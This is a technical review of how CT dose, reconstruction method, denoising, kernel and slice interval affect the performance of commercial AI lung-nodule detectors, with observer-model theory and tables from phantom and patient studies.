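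The inequality compares an image with whatever software computes from that image. It does not rank two reconstructions of the same raw data, because each may lose something that the other keeps. In a simplified case, two X-ray lines measure the same quantity, one with ten times as many photons as the other. Model-based IR weights the lines by photon count, while FBP weights them equally, so the model-based average has a third of the variance of the FBP average. Once FBP has mixed the two lines, no later filter can separate them. Model-based IR, and DLR that works on the raw data, can therefore keep information that an FBP image has lost, although neither can keep more than the raw data contain. Tsuchiya and colleagues found that a commercial detector did better on DLR than on FBP images at ultra-low dose, which does not conflict with the inequality.

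### Detectability, with an example in two bands

Imaging physicists use the word observer for any rule that turns an image into a score, with higher scores meaning that a lesion is more likely. The detectability index, d′, measures how well the scores separate the two kinds of image:

d′ = (m₁ − m₀)/σ

Here m₁ is the average score with a nodule, m₀ the average without one, and σ the standard deviation of the score. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76 and a d′ of 2 to an AUC of 0.92.

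Model observers differ in how much information they use. The ideal observer uses the full probability distribution of the image with and without the nodule. The Hotelling observer is the best of those that only add up weighted pixel values, and its weights account for the strength and texture of the noise. A channelized Hotelling observer first reduces the image to the outputs of a few filters, often chosen to imitate human vision. The non-prewhitening observer uses the expected shape of the nodule as its weights and ignores noise texture. According to *A practical approach to the spatial‐domain calculation of nonprewhitening model observers*, the non-prewhitening observer's results correlate well with those of human readers on tomographic images with correlated noise.

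A small example shows how much this knowledge matters. Imagine an image with only two numbers, one for coarse detail and one for fine detail. A nodule adds 2 to each. The noise variance is 1 in the coarse band and 9 in the fine band, much as FBP noise is strongest in fine detail. For an observer with weights a and b,

d′ = (2a + 2b)/√(a² × 1 + b² × 9)

The ideal weights are the signal divided by the noise variance in each band, so a = 2 and b = 2/9. These give a d′ of √(4/1 + 4/9) = 2.11. An observer that ignores noise texture uses the signal itself, (2, 2), as its weights and has a d′ of 8/√40 = 1.26.

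If a filter reduces the fine band to a third, the signal becomes (2, 2/3) and the noise variance (1, 1). The ideal observer adjusts its weights and its d′ stays at 2.11. The other observer's d′ rises to 2.11 as well, because the noise is now equally strong in both bands and ignoring its texture no longer lowers d′. A filter that deletes the fine band leaves both observers with a d′ of 2/1 = 2.00.

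| Image | Ideal observer, d′ | Observer that ignores texture, d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 2.11 | 1.26 |
| Fine band reduced to a third | 2.11 | 2.11 |
| Fine band deleted | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Deleting the fine band raises the weaker observer's AUC from 0.81 to 0.92. It also removes information that the ideal observer uses, lowering that observer's AUC from 0.93 to 0.92.

Physicists commonly calculate the detectability index (d′) for the non-prewhitening observer in the Fourier domain, but *Nonprewhitening model observers in the Fourier and spatial domain* warns that modern reconstruction algorithms can undermine the validity of this calculation. Published d′ values for iterative and deep learning reconstruction therefore deserve more caution than those for filtered back projection.

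### Why a trained network is not ideal

A neural network does not ignore noise texture on purpose. It has to learn the texture, along with the appearance of nodules, from a limited number of labelled examples. Turgeman and Tirer show what this costs in a simple model. Each case is a list of d numbers, the two classes differ in their average values, and the classifier estimates those averages from N examples per class. Its error rate is approximately

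Q(√S / √(1 + (d/(2S) + 1)/N + d/(4SN²)))

where S is the squared separation of the classes relative to the noise, and Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. The terms with N in the denominator come from errors in the estimated averages. These errors build up over all d numbers, including those that contain only noise.

With S = 2.25, d = 2,000 and N = 500, the formula gives an error rate of 13.8%, compared with 6.7% for the ideal classifier. Processing that discards 1,000 of the dimensions but keeps the whole difference between the classes lowers the rate to 10.6%. With 50,000 examples per class, the same processing lowers it only from 6.8% to 6.7%. Turgeman and Tirer prove that this kind of processing helps for any finite N when the classes have equal numbers of examples, and that it can be learned from unlabelled data.

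They also tested the idea on ordinary photographs with added noise. They trained one classifier on the noisy photographs and another on versions cleaned by a separate denoising network. Denoising reduced the errors, and the relative benefit was largest at an intermediate number of training examples. Unexpectedly, this peak benefit was greater at the lower of the two noise levels. Labelled nodules are scarce compared with photographs, which favours denoising before training. However, the theorem assumes that processing preserves the whole difference between the classes, and a CT denoiser isn't guaranteed to do that for a 4 mm ground-glass nodule.

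### What happens when the weights are fixed

In the two-band example, each observer's weights were recalculated for the filtered images, which is usually not possible with an installed product. For example, a detector might have the ideal weights for unfiltered images, (2, 2/9), and a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate. Without a nodule, its score averages 0 with a standard deviation of 2.11, so the threshold is 1.645 × 2.11 = 3.47. With a nodule, the score averages 4.44, and the detector finds about 68% of nodules.

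The hospital then switches on the filter that reduces the fine band to a third. The average score for images with a nodule drops to 4.15 and the standard deviation to 2.01, while the threshold stays at 3.47. Sensitivity falls to about 63%, and the false positive rate falls to about 4%. The filtered image contains as much information as the unfiltered one, and an observer that ignores texture would have performed better with it.

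Most of this loss comes from the threshold. Lowering it until false positives are back at 5% would raise sensitivity to 66%, and recovering the rest would require new weights. AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, stays at about 0.93.

Machine-learning researchers use the term "distribution shift" for such a difference between training images and later input. Processing can also reduce the shift, and Turgeman and Tirer point out that it should help a fixed classifier if it brings the images closer to those used in training. The benefit depends on this resemblance, which cleaner images may or may not have.

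*Task-Adaptive Low-Dose CT Reconstruction* (2025) gives an extreme case of this benefit. A pre-trained segmentation network, which outlines structures, had an average Dice score of 0.87 on full-dose images (1 means perfect overlap with the reference outline) but 0.03 on low-dose images. Reconstructions tuned to the segmentation task raised the low-dose score to between 0.63 and 0.71 without changing the network. The network had presumably learned from images much like the full-dose ones, so removing noise made its input more like its training images.

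*Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of NCCT Slice Classification* (2026), a study of head CT, found that image processing can make noisy slices more similar to the reference but worsen their classification. A neural network processed slices with simulated noise before a fixed classifier analysed them. The processed slices became more similar to the reference as the noise simulation setting increased, but processing improved classification only at the lowest setting and worsened it at higher ones. On scans from another source, processing had no clear benefit at the lowest setting and significantly worsened classification at settings 5 to 40. Distribution shift, over-smoothing or a change in overall brightness could explain these results, but the experiment did not establish the cause. Training the image processing with the diagnostic task in mind did not reliably prevent the decline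 in classification.

Reconstruction networks, which make the images, can fail for the same reason. In *Agentic Autoresearch for CT Reconstruction* (2026), the method that ranked first on noiseless data scored 0.00 when tested with noise it had not been trained on. After retraining on noisy data, it scored 0.958 and ranked first again. A method that uses a model of the scanner in its calculations scored 0.935 without retraining and 0.936 with it. Such methods may therefore be safer when the dose varies.

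A visible change in texture does not always affect a detector. Soliman (2026), in *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI*, ran a nodule detector with fixed weights on pairs of images reconstructed from the same raw scans, one with a soft kernel and the other with a very sharp kernel. The sharp kernel raised the high-frequency part of the noise power spectrum about fivefold, but the detector's confidence did not change significantly over 155 nodules. The comparison included only nodules that the detector found with both kernels, so it could not reveal complete misses.

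In a separate test, Soliman added simulated noise to scans, and the network's confidence fell, mainly for nodules under 6 mm. The noise was not calibrated to any scanner, so the size of this effect is uncertain. Soliman also examined the features the network computes for 737 nodules on scanners from four manufacturers. Switching from a soft to a sharp kernel moved these features in nearly the same direction for every manufacturer. The features can therefore shift by a large and consistent amount even when the confidence scores change little.

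### Detection after neural denoising

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021) made one of the first systematic measurements of how denoising affects images in *Assessing the Impact of Deep Neural Network-based Image Denoising*. They simulated small nuclear medicine images, half of them with a faint lesion at a known place, and trained denoising networks of 3 to 13 layers. Deeper networks produced images closer to the noise-free originals. Average pixel error fell from 75.4 in the noisy images to 13.1 with three layers and 11.5 with thirteen.

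All five observers in the main comparison, however, detected lesions better on the original noisy images than on the denoised ones. For the near-ideal and Hotelling observers, the loss grew with the depth of the denoiser. The loss was greatest for small lesions and not significant for the largest. Li and colleagues traced it in a simpler, linear network, where detection performance held through all the inner layers and dropped at the last one, which merges many feature maps into a single image. With 15 layers, the AUC fell from 0.638 to 0.616.

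Only a shallow neural network detected lesions better after denoising, and only with a three-layer denoiser. The benefit disappeared when either the detector or the denoiser was made deeper. The observer that ignores noise texture did not improve, unlike in the two-band example. A likely reason is that the simulated noise was uncorrelated from pixel to pixel, so denoising had no uneven noise texture to correct. CT noise is correlated, so the result may not carry over to CT scans.

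Later work supports the idea that the benefit of a cleaner image depends on the observer's capacity. In *Observer-usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric*, Lu, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) added artificial lesions to brain MRI scans, degraded the scans and restored them with a neural network. They trained detectors of five sizes on each type of image, so distribution shift does not explain the results. In one setting, the smaller detectors did better on the restored images and the larger ones did better on the degraded images. When the task was to tell whether a scan had zero, one or two lesions, restoration helped detectors of every size, but it helped the larger ones less. Lu and colleagues describe this as a difference in usable information, meaning the information a given family of algorithms can extract. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase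 when software processes the image.

In *One Step Is Optimal*, Sereda and Jha (2026) inserted faint round lesions into low-dose abdominal CT images and applied denoisers trained in several ways. They measured detectability (d′) with a channelized Hotelling observer in 27 runs. For lesions 160 HU brighter than their surroundings, d′ fell in every run, by 7 to 8% on average. For 40 HU lesions, the denoisers trained on pairs of low-dose and full-dose images raised d′ by 2.4%.

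Neither change would matter much in practice. Detection of the 160 HU lesions was almost perfect before denoising, with a d′ of about 6, and remained so afterward. For the 40 HU lesions, the gain corresponds to a rise in AUC from about 0.857 to 0.863. Even on the full-dose images, d′ was only about 2% higher, so the denoisers had little to recover. The observer also knew the exact shape and position of each lesion, which made the task much easier than searching a whole scan. Sereda and Jha found no clear increase in false lesion-like signals.

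The experiment closest to lung screening used a commercial nodule detector. Chen, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of deep learning‐based image denoising on low‐dose CT*, took chest scans with an average output of 6.6 mGy and added noise to simulate a tenth of the dose. They cleaned the noisy images with seven research denoisers and ran the detector on every version. The detector found all 26 solid nodules in every version, so the experiment could not show whether denoising helps or harms the detection of solid nodules.

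The results for 15 subsolid nodules show that the same denoiser can help the detector find one faint nodule and make it miss another. The detector found three of the nodules at full dose but missed them at low dose. Three of the seven denoisers recovered one of these, only one denoiser recovered another, and none recovered the third. The detector found a fourth nodule on the unprocessed low-dose scan but missed it after processing with six of the seven denoisers. Denoising also revealed two nodules that the detector had missed even at full dose. Chen and colleagues did not report false positives, so the extra detections may have come with more of them. Fifteen nodules are also too few to rank the denoisers.

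### Why PSNR and SSIM can rise while detection does not

Developers usually judge denoisers by how closely the output matches a clean reference image. The most common score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels (dB):

PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(MAX/RMSE)

MAX is the largest pixel value and RMSE is the root-mean-square difference between the two images. Halving the RMSE raises the PSNR by 6 dB. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the images in small windows:

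SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂))

Here μ is each image's average brightness in the window, σ² is its brightness variance, and σₓᵧ is the covariance between the two images. The constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by very small numbers. Identical images score 1.

Both scores average over the whole image, and a nodule is a tiny part of it. In a 512 by 512 image that covers 35 cm, a 6 mm nodule occupies about 60 of 262,144 pixels. Suppose a denoiser lowers the RMSE from 100 to 50 HU, which raises the PSNR by 6 dB. If it also erased a ground-glass nodule 270 HU brighter than the lung, the PSNR would fall by only 0.03 dB.

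The two-band example has the same problem. The expected squared error of the unfiltered image is 1 + 9 = 10. Deleting the fine band leaves the coarse band's error of 1, plus 2² = 4 for the missing signal if there is a nodule. The error therefore falls to 5 in images with a nodule, raising PSNR by 3 dB, and to 1 in images without one, raising it by 10 dB. However, the ideal observer's d′ drops from 2.11 to 2.00.

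Image-quality scores can also improve when detection gets worse. In the setting where Lu and colleagues' larger detectors did worse on restored images, restoration had raised PSNR from 15.7 to 30.0 dB and SSIM from 0.43 to 0.89. Sereda and Jha's best-performing denoisers gained about 4 dB in PSNR. In the chest study, all seven denoisers improved both scores significantly, including the six that made the detector miss a nodule it had found without denoising.

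Training a denoiser for detection can produce the reverse pattern. Li, Li and Anastasio (2024), in *Investigating the use of signal detection information in supervised learning-based image denoising*, inserted realistic nodules into patches of lung from chest CT and simulated low-dose scans. They first trained a denoiser to minimise pixel error, and then retrained its last layers to minimise

(1 − λ) × pixel error + λ × detection error

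AUC rose as λ, the weight on detection, increased. At λ = 0.99, with four layers retrained, pixel error was 68% higher than before retraining, SSIM had fallen from 0.94 to 0.87, and the images looked blurrier. At λ = 0.7, the denoiser kept most of its pixel accuracy and detection still improved considerably. However, a denoiser retrained for nodules in a fixed position helped significantly less when the nodules could appear anywhere. *Task-based Regularization in Penalized Least-Squares for Binary Signal Detection Tasks* (2025) also preserved information about lesions by adding a detection term, but to a conventional denoising method.

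Pixel similarity can even favour the wrong type of network. In *A comparative analysis of image harmonization techniques*, Yadav, Welland and colleagues (2025) made nine versions of each of 100 low-dose chest scans, one for each combination of three doses and three kernels, and trained several networks to convert them to one reference version. Networks trained only to match pixels had the highest PSNR and SSIM. GANs best reproduced the numerical features that machine-learning models extract from images, but Yadav and colleagues did not test whether this improved diagnosis. AAPM's Task Group 233 recommends task-based measures such as d′ for comparing images that may differ in noise texture or resolution, as images from almost any two reconstruction methods do.

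## Choosing dose and reconstruction for finding nodules

In tests of commercial nodule detectors, the dose and the detector have usually mattered more than the choice between iterative and deep learning reconstruction. But FBP can leave so much noise at the lowest doses that a detector stops working. Most of the evidence comes from phantoms, since researchers know exactly how many nodules a phantom contains and can scan it as often as they like.

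### One detector at six doses

Tsuchiya and colleagues used solid and ground-glass spheres of 3, 5, 8 and 12 mm as nodules. They placed all eight at each of four sites in their phantom: the top, middle and base of the outer lung, and beside the vessels. They scanned it on a Canon scanner at two tube voltages and three tube currents, giving six dose levels from 5.1 to 0.1 mGy, and repeated every scan three times. They reconstructed each scan in 1 mm slices with FBP, AIDR 3D (hybrid IR), FIRST (MBIR) and AiCE (DLR), and ran a commercial Fujifilm detector on all of them. Each combination of dose and reconstruction therefore gave the detector 96 chances to find a nodule. Twelve of these were 3 mm ground-glass nodules, which are below the detector's specified size and which it never found.

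The table shows the percentage of the 96 that the software found.

| Reconstruction | 5.1 mGy | 2.5 mGy | 1.2 mGy | 0.6 mGy | 0.3 mGy | 0.1 mGy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBP | 74.0 | 71.8 | 68.8 | 64.6 | 54.2 | 0 |
| Hybrid IR | 72.9 | 75.0 | 72.9 | 71.9 | 69.8 | 62.5 |
| MBIR | 80.2 | 78.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 70.8 | 63.5 |
| DLR | 74.0 | 72.9 | 71.9 | 72.9 | 69.8 | 65.6 |

At 0.1 mGy, the software found nothing on the FBP images. Inside the 12 mm solid nodules, the HU values had a standard deviation of about 1,200 HU, more than the 1,000 HU contrast between nodule and lung. Hybrid IR, MBIR and DLR each reduced the standard deviation to between 125 and 132 HU, which was enough for the software to find 60, 61 and 63 of the 96 nodules, respectively.

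DLR did better than hybrid IR at this dose only because of one nodule, a 5 mm solid one at the top of the lung. The software found it in all three scans with DLR and in none with hybrid IR.

DLR led at only two of the six doses, although Tsuchiya and colleagues conclude that it gave the highest detection rates. MBIR led at three, including 5.1 mGy, where it gave six more detections than DLR, all of them 3 mm solid or 5 mm ground-glass nodules. At 1.2 mGy, the dose closest to that of a screening scan, the four methods each gave between 66 and 70 detections, and hybrid IR gave the most.

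Image quality did not predict these results. At 1.2 mGy, the contrast of a solid nodule divided by the noise in the lung was about 5 with FBP, 32 with DLR and 117 with MBIR, yet the software found 66, 69 and 68 nodules, respectively. This detector apparently needs a minimum image quality but gains little from further improvement. Tsuchiya and colleagues suggest that its training data may have included images from several manufacturers and reconstruction methods, which would make it tolerant of differences above that minimum.

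False positives also differed little between the methods. The software marked about three or four per scan at the five higher doses. At 0.1 mGy it marked none with FBP, 0.8 with hybrid IR, 0.9 with MBIR and 1.3 with DLR, so DLR's three extra detections came with slightly more false positives.

The detector's official sensitivity is 78.4%. For nodules large enough to meet its specification, sensitivity at 0.3 mGy was 80 or 81% with hybrid IR, MBIR and DLR, but 62% with FBP. At 0.1 mGy, the best result was 75%, with DLR. For this product and phantom, noise reduction lowered the acceptable dose to about 0.3 mGy, but not to 0.1 mGy.

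### Nodules outside the recognised lung

The Fujifilm detector first marks which part of the image is lung, then searches for nodules only inside that region. With FBP at 0.1 mGy, strong noise made the first step fail, so the detector missed even the 12 mm nodules. Two radiologists, who knew where the nodules were, could still see 60 of the 96 in the same images, so the images still contained much of the information, but the software could not use it.

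Most of the other missed solid nodules had the same cause. With hybrid IR at 0.1 mGy, the software left out the part of the lung that held the 5 mm nodule at the top. MBIR had the highest contrast-to-noise ratio of the four methods, but it caused this error more often than hybrid IR or DLR. On MBIR images, the software missed a 12 mm solid nodule in two of 12 chances at 1.2 mGy, and again at 0.6 mGy. It also missed some 5 mm solid nodules at every dose of 1.2 mGy or lower.

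These misses are few but important, because a faulty lung outline can hide a nodule of any size, whereas noise normally hides small and faint nodules first. A patient with a 12 mm solid nodule needs another scan in three months, while a 3 mm nodule doesn't change the patient's care. With DLR, the software found every solid nodule of 5 mm or more at all six doses. This result supports DLR more strongly than its lead of three detections does, but it comes from a single detection program, and other products may outline the lung differently.

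A user can check for the fault if the software displays the region it has marked as lung, which is how Tsuchiya and colleagues found it. They could not have told from detection scores alone whether the software had overlooked a nodule or never searched the area containing it.

### Four detectors on the same images

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Evaluation of Four Deep Learning-Based CAD Systems and Manual Reading*, compared four commercial CAD systems. They arranged 169 artificial nodules (71 solid, 59 ground-glass and 39 part-solid) in 60 layouts in a chest phantom. They scanned each layout on a Siemens scanner at three doses and reconstructed every scan with FBP, ADMIRE at strength 3 and ADMIRE at strength 5, each with a smooth and a sharp kernel, producing 1,080 image sets. They did not test DLR.

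The table gives the results at 5.71, 1.76 and 0.15 mGy, in that order, averaged over the six reconstructions.

| Detector | Sensitivity, all nodules | Sensitivity, ground-glass | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| InferRead CT Lung (Infervision) | 0.97, 0.96, 0.88 | 0.93, 0.87, 0.65 | 0.89, 0.80, 0.66 |
| Lung CAD (Siemens) | 0.63, 0.67, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.51, 0.52 | 0.92, 0.95, 0.96 |
| uAI-ChestCare (United Imaging) | 0.96, 0.95, 0.85 | 0.96, 0.92, 0.71 | 0.92, 0.94, 0.84 |
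| LungDoc (Shukun) | 0.98, 0.97, 0.91 | 0.97, 0.91, 0.78 | 0.80, 0.84, 0.91 |

Three of the detectors lost 0.07 to 0.11 in sensitivity between the highest and the lowest dose, nearly all of it on ground-glass nodules. At 0.15 mGy these three still found at least 95% of the solid nodules and 97% of the part-solid ones, but their sensitivity for ground-glass nodules had dropped by 0.19 to 0.28. Of that drop, 0.04 to 0.06 had already occurred at 1.76 mGy, an ordinary screening dose, although overall sensitivity had hardly changed.

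The Siemens detector found more nodules as the dose fell, though it still had the lowest sensitivity of the four at every dose. Chen, Gao and colleagues give no reason for the gain. They also lowered the tube voltage and, for the lowest dose, added a tin filter that removes low-energy X-rays, so the lower dose itself may not be the cause.

Specificity also changed in different directions, falling from 0.89 to 0.66 with InferRead and rising from 0.80 to 0.91 with LungDoc. The absolute values are hard to translate into practice because a lung has no natural number of nodule-free places, so specificity depends on how researchers count them. Still, the fall with InferRead suggests that measuring sensitivity alone can miss much of the loss in performance at a lower dose.

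Reconstruction affected sensitivity less than dose did. Switching from FBP to ADMIRE at strength 5 raised sensitivity by 0.04 or 0.05 in three detectors and lowered it by 0.02 in the Siemens detector. InferRead's specificity rose more, from 0.72 to 0.84. These figures are averages over all three doses, so the benefit may be larger at the lowest dose.

Chen, Gao and colleagues also report that uAI-ChestCare and LungDoc still performed acceptably for clinical use at 0.15 mGy with FBP and the sharp kernel. The total failure that Tsuchiya and colleagues saw with FBP occurred in one detector at one very low dose, so it is not a general property of FBP. A hospital cannot tell from the reconstruction alone whether its own product will fail the same way. Each of the four detectors performed best with a different combination of dose, kernel and algorithm, so no single setting can be recommended for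 all of them.

### Tube voltage and the strength of iterative reconstruction

The tube voltage sets the energy of the X-rays, and a technologist can reach the same dose with a low voltage and a high current or the reverse. Yao, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of tube voltage, radiation dose and adaptive statistical iterative reconstruction*, tested whether the choice of voltage affects a commercial AI nodule detector from the Chinese company YITU. They put 12 nodules in a phantom, one for each combination of four sizes and three densities (100, −630 and −800 HU). They scanned the phantom at three ultra-low doses, five times at 70 kV and five times at 100 kV for each dose, and reconstructed the scans with FBP and with ASIR-V at 30, 50 and 70%.

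Voltage made no significant difference to the overall detection rate at any dose, but the rate rose with dose. The software found about 59% of the nodules at 0.1 mSv, 72% at 0.33 mSv and 75% at 0.52 mSv, compared with 80% on a 1.28 mSv reference scan. Most of the gain came between 0.1 and 0.33 mSv, and nearly quadrupling the dose from 0.33 to 1.28 mSv added only eight percentage points.

The strength of the iterative reconstruction made no significant difference either, and the pattern was inconsistent. At 0.32 mSv and 100 kV, the software found 50% of the ground-glass nodules with FBP and 70% with ASIR-V at 70% strength. At 0.51 mSv and the same voltage, FBP did slightly better than any ASIR-V setting. There were only eight ground-glass nodules, each scanned five times, so one nodule can account for 12.5 percentage points.

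Results were more consistent for a 5 mm solid nodule scanned at 0.51 mSv and 100 kV. The software found it in all five scans with FBP and with ASIR-V at 30% and 50%, but missed it in all five at 70%. Random noise is unlikely to produce this split, so the strongest setting probably changed the nodule's appearance enough to put it below the software's threshold. This is only one nodule, but the result gives some reason to prefer a moderate ASIR-V strength.

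Detection with FBP did not collapse in this experiment. Even at 0.1 mSv, the software found every solid nodule. That dose was about twice the lowest used by Tsuchiya and colleagues (0.1 mGy, or roughly 0.05 mSv). Nodules were also easier to detect in this phantom because its lungs contained air instead of foam, which gave a −630 HU nodule a contrast of about 370 HU instead of 270 HU.

Older software depended much more on the reconstruction. In *Optimization of a chest computed tomography protocol*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested GE's Lung VCAR on ground-glass nodules of 6, 8 and 10 mm, using 180 combinations of voltage, current, slice thickness and ASIR-V strength. The average detection rate was low throughout, rising from 5% with FBP to 17% with ASIR-V at 90%. The software found the nodules in two of 540 chances on 0.625 mm slices, compared with 78 on 1.25 mm slices. Advice to use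 the strongest iterative setting for detection may have originated with software like this, and results from newer products give it little support.

### What patient scans add

HealthDay's *Sensitivity Reduced on Low-Dose Pediatric CT Scans for Small Lung Nodules* (2024) describes a test of two publicly available nodule detectors, FlyerScan and one from the MONAI project, by Russell Hardie of the University of Dayton and colleagues. The 73 patients had a mean age of 14.7 years, and each had a standard-dose and a low-dose scan at the same visit. The researchers set both detectors to allow two false positives per scan, so their sensitivities can be compared.

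FlyerScan found 76.9% of the 247 nodules at standard dose and 66.8% at low dose. MONAI found 67.6% at standard dose and 62.3% at low dose.

| Nodule size | FlyerScan, standard dose | FlyerScan, low dose | MONAI, standard dose | MONAI, low dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 mm | 33 | 24 | 16 | 13 |
| 4 mm | 46 | 42 | 39 | 30 |
| 5 mm | 38 | 33 | 32 | 31 |
| 6 mm | 27 | 20 | 24 | 24 |

FlyerScan lost 25 nodules in these four rows and MONAI lost 13, which accounts for each detector's entire net loss. At 7 mm and above, the lower dose had no consistent effect. The losses were concentrated in small nodules, which agrees with the phantom results. Both detectors were trained on adults, whose chests are larger and whose nodules have different causes, so the absolute figures may not apply to screening.

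Photon-counting CT may make very low doses more practical. Its detectors register X-ray photons one at a time rather than adding up their energy, as conventional detectors do, and this largely keeps electronic noise out of the measurement. AuntMinnie's *PCCT reduces dose on lung cancer screening CT* reports on a study in which Bjarne Kerber and colleagues at University Hospital Zürich scanned 101 patients twice on a photon-counting scanner, at 0.65 and 0.11 mGy, and ran detection software on the scans. At 0.11 mGy, the software's sensitivity was 94% overall, 95% for solid nodules and 86% for subsolid ones, with the 0.65 mGy scan as the reference.

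At a similar dose on a conventional scanner, the three more sensitive detectors tested by Chen, Gao and colleagues found 65 to 78% of ground-glass nodules. The gap does not measure the new detector's contribution, because Kerber and colleagues grouped part-solid nodules, which are easier to find, with ground-glass ones. They also counted only nodules identified on a scan that was itself low-dose, so their calculation left out any nodule too faint to identify on either scan.

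Neither study compared reconstructions. Very few patient studies have run a detector on IR and DLR images of the same scans, and the evidence for DLR in detection comes mainly from phantoms. Chen, Liu and Yang's 2026 experiment comes closest, but it tested research denoisers instead of a scanner's own IR and DLR. An older patient study by Yanagawa and colleagues, cited by Kang and colleagues, compared IR with FBP. At routine dose, the sensitivity of detection software rose from 54% without iterative reconstruction to 61% at half strength and 71% at full strength.

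### Why radiologists' results do not settle the question

There are many more studies of radiologists reading such images, and several favour deep learning. In *Deep learning-based image domain reconstruction enhances image quality and pulmonary nodule detection* (July 2025), Ye, Xu and colleagues scanned 210 screening participants at 0.81 and 0.17 mSv. On the 0.17 mSv images with ASIR-V, three radiologists found 82.1% of the 463 nodules visible at the higher dose, and 87.0% after a neural network had denoised those images. Applied Radiology's *Deep Learning Reconstruction for Ultra Low-dose Lung Screening CT Finds More Nodules* describes a smaller gain, from 73.3% with ASIR-V to 75.8% with deep learning reconstruction, in a Shanghai study of 203 people scanned in 2020 at 0.07 or 0.14 mSv.

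Jo, Ahn and colleagues (2023), in *75% radiation dose reduction using deep learning reconstruction on low-dose chest CT*, tested whether deep learning could make up for a lower dose. They scanned 100 patients once each on a scanner with two X-ray tubes, one of which delivered a quarter of the radiation, to get both a full-dose and a quarter-dose image. Three radiologists looked for nodules in Lung-RADS categories 3 and 4. They found 76.4% on quarter-dose images denoised with ClariCT.AI and 72.2% on full-dose images with ADMIRE, with equal numbers of false positives. The difference was not significant, and the quarter-dose images met the study's test of non-inferiority. Only four of the 48 nodules were subsolid, so the study could hardly have shown whether radiologists miss more faint nodules at the lower dose.

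Image quality affected radiologists far more than detection software when both read the phantom images of Chen, Gao and colleagues. When the reconstruction changed from FBP to ADMIRE at strength 5, the four radiologists' sensitivity rose from 0.63 to 0.81, while the four detectors' sensitivity changed by between −0.02 and +0.05. When the dose fell from 5.71 to 0.15 mGy, the radiologists' sensitivity fell by 0.20, about twice as much as that of the worst-affected detector.

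Christe, Szucs-Farkas and colleagues (2013) had earlier found the reverse in *Optimal Dose Levels in Screening Chest CT for Unimpaired Detection and Volumetry*. When they lowered the dose to about an eighth, using FBP throughout, the software's sensitivity for ground-glass nodules dropped from 59% to 21%, while that of three radiologists dropped only from 95% to 85%. A change in radiologists' performance therefore doesn't predict how much a detector's performance will change, or even which of the two is more sensitive to noise.

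One reason for the mismatch is that radiologists miss nodules partly through lapses of attention. When Jo and colleagues looked again at the nodules their readers had missed, they found them about equally visible in both types of image, which suggests human error rather than poor image quality. Software does not tire, so a cleaner or more comfortable image cannot help it in this way.

Radiologists can also get used to a new texture with practice, whereas a detector with fixed weights doesn't change until the manufacturer retrains it. Jo and colleagues suggest that their readers rated the iterative images at least as highly as the denoised ones, despite more measured noise, partly because they were used to IR.

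Finally, people and software often work from different images. Jo and colleagues' readers worked mainly with smooth 3 mm slices and used sharp 1 mm slices for detail. They rated the denoised images lower on every aspect of quality for the sharp slices, which are the type many detectors analyse. Ye and colleagues and Jo and colleagues both tested image-domain denoising instead of a scanner's own DLR, so their results do not transfer directly to DLR, even for radiologists. The review *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* warns that DLR can change the performance of AI that analyses its images.

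### Slice interval and kernel

A wide interval between slices can make a detector miss more nodules than the choice of reconstruction does. Soliman (2026), in *Reconstruction Interval Z-Phase Dependence of AI Detection Sensitivity*, ran the MONAI detector on 154 public chest scans with 408 nodules that all four radiologists had agreed on. The detector found 84.8% of them at an interval of 1 mm, 82.4% at 3 mm and 71.6% at 5 mm.

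Soliman also asked whether detection depends on where a nodule lies between two slices. At 5 mm, sensitivity ranged from 61.9% to 79.5% across five groups of positions. Soliman concludes that two patients scanned with the same protocol can have quite different chances of detection, but much of the variation at 5 mm may be random. At 1 mm, where position should hardly matter, the groups ranged even more widely, from 78.5% to 98.5%. Sensitivity at 5 mm was also low both for nodules midway between slices, as expected, and for nodules centred on a slice, which simple averaging does not explain.

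Detection varied more consistently with the ratio of interval to nodule diameter. It was 92.4% when the interval was less than half the diameter and 61.4% when the interval was at least as large as the diameter. Small nodules have higher ratios and are also harder to find at any interval, so the ratio does not explain the whole difference. Slices of about 1 mm remain the safe choice for current detectors, and 5 mm slices are a poor choice with any reconstruction.

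The evidence on kernels is mixed. In the phantom study by Chen, Gao and colleagues, all four detectors were more sensitive with the smooth kernel, by 0.04 to 0.10, and uAI-ChestCare's specificity was 0.99 with the smooth kernel and 0.82 with the sharp one. But Soliman's other 2026 experiments linked noise to weaker detection and the kernel mainly to shifts in measured size. Soliman also cites Mao, Heuvelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules*, as finding that the kernel changed how an algorithm classified nodules but not whether it found them. The Fujifilm detector requires a lung kernel, so a hospital that switched all its scans to a smooth kernel would be using that detector outside its specification. Until a hospital has tested its own product, the kernel specified by the manufacturer is the better choice.

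### Matching the reconstruction to the dose and the nodule

In the experiment by Tsuchiya and colleagues, detection rates by nodule size and type show where reconstruction makes a difference. Each cell gives the percentage detected out of 12 chances, first at 1.2 mGy and then at 0.1 mGy.

| Nodule | FBP | Hybrid IR | MBIR | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid, 12 mm | 100, 0 | 100, 100 | 83, 100 | 100, 100 |
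| Solid, 8 mm | 100, 0 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
| Solid, 5 mm | 100, 0 | 100, 75 | 83, 92 | 100, 100 |
| Solid, 3 mm | 33, 0 | 42, 25 | 67, 17 | 33, 25 |
| Ground-glass, 12 mm | 100, 0 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
| Ground-glass, 8 mm | 100, 0 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 92, 100 |
| Ground-glass, 5 mm | 17, 0 | 42, 0 | 33, 0 | 50, 0 |

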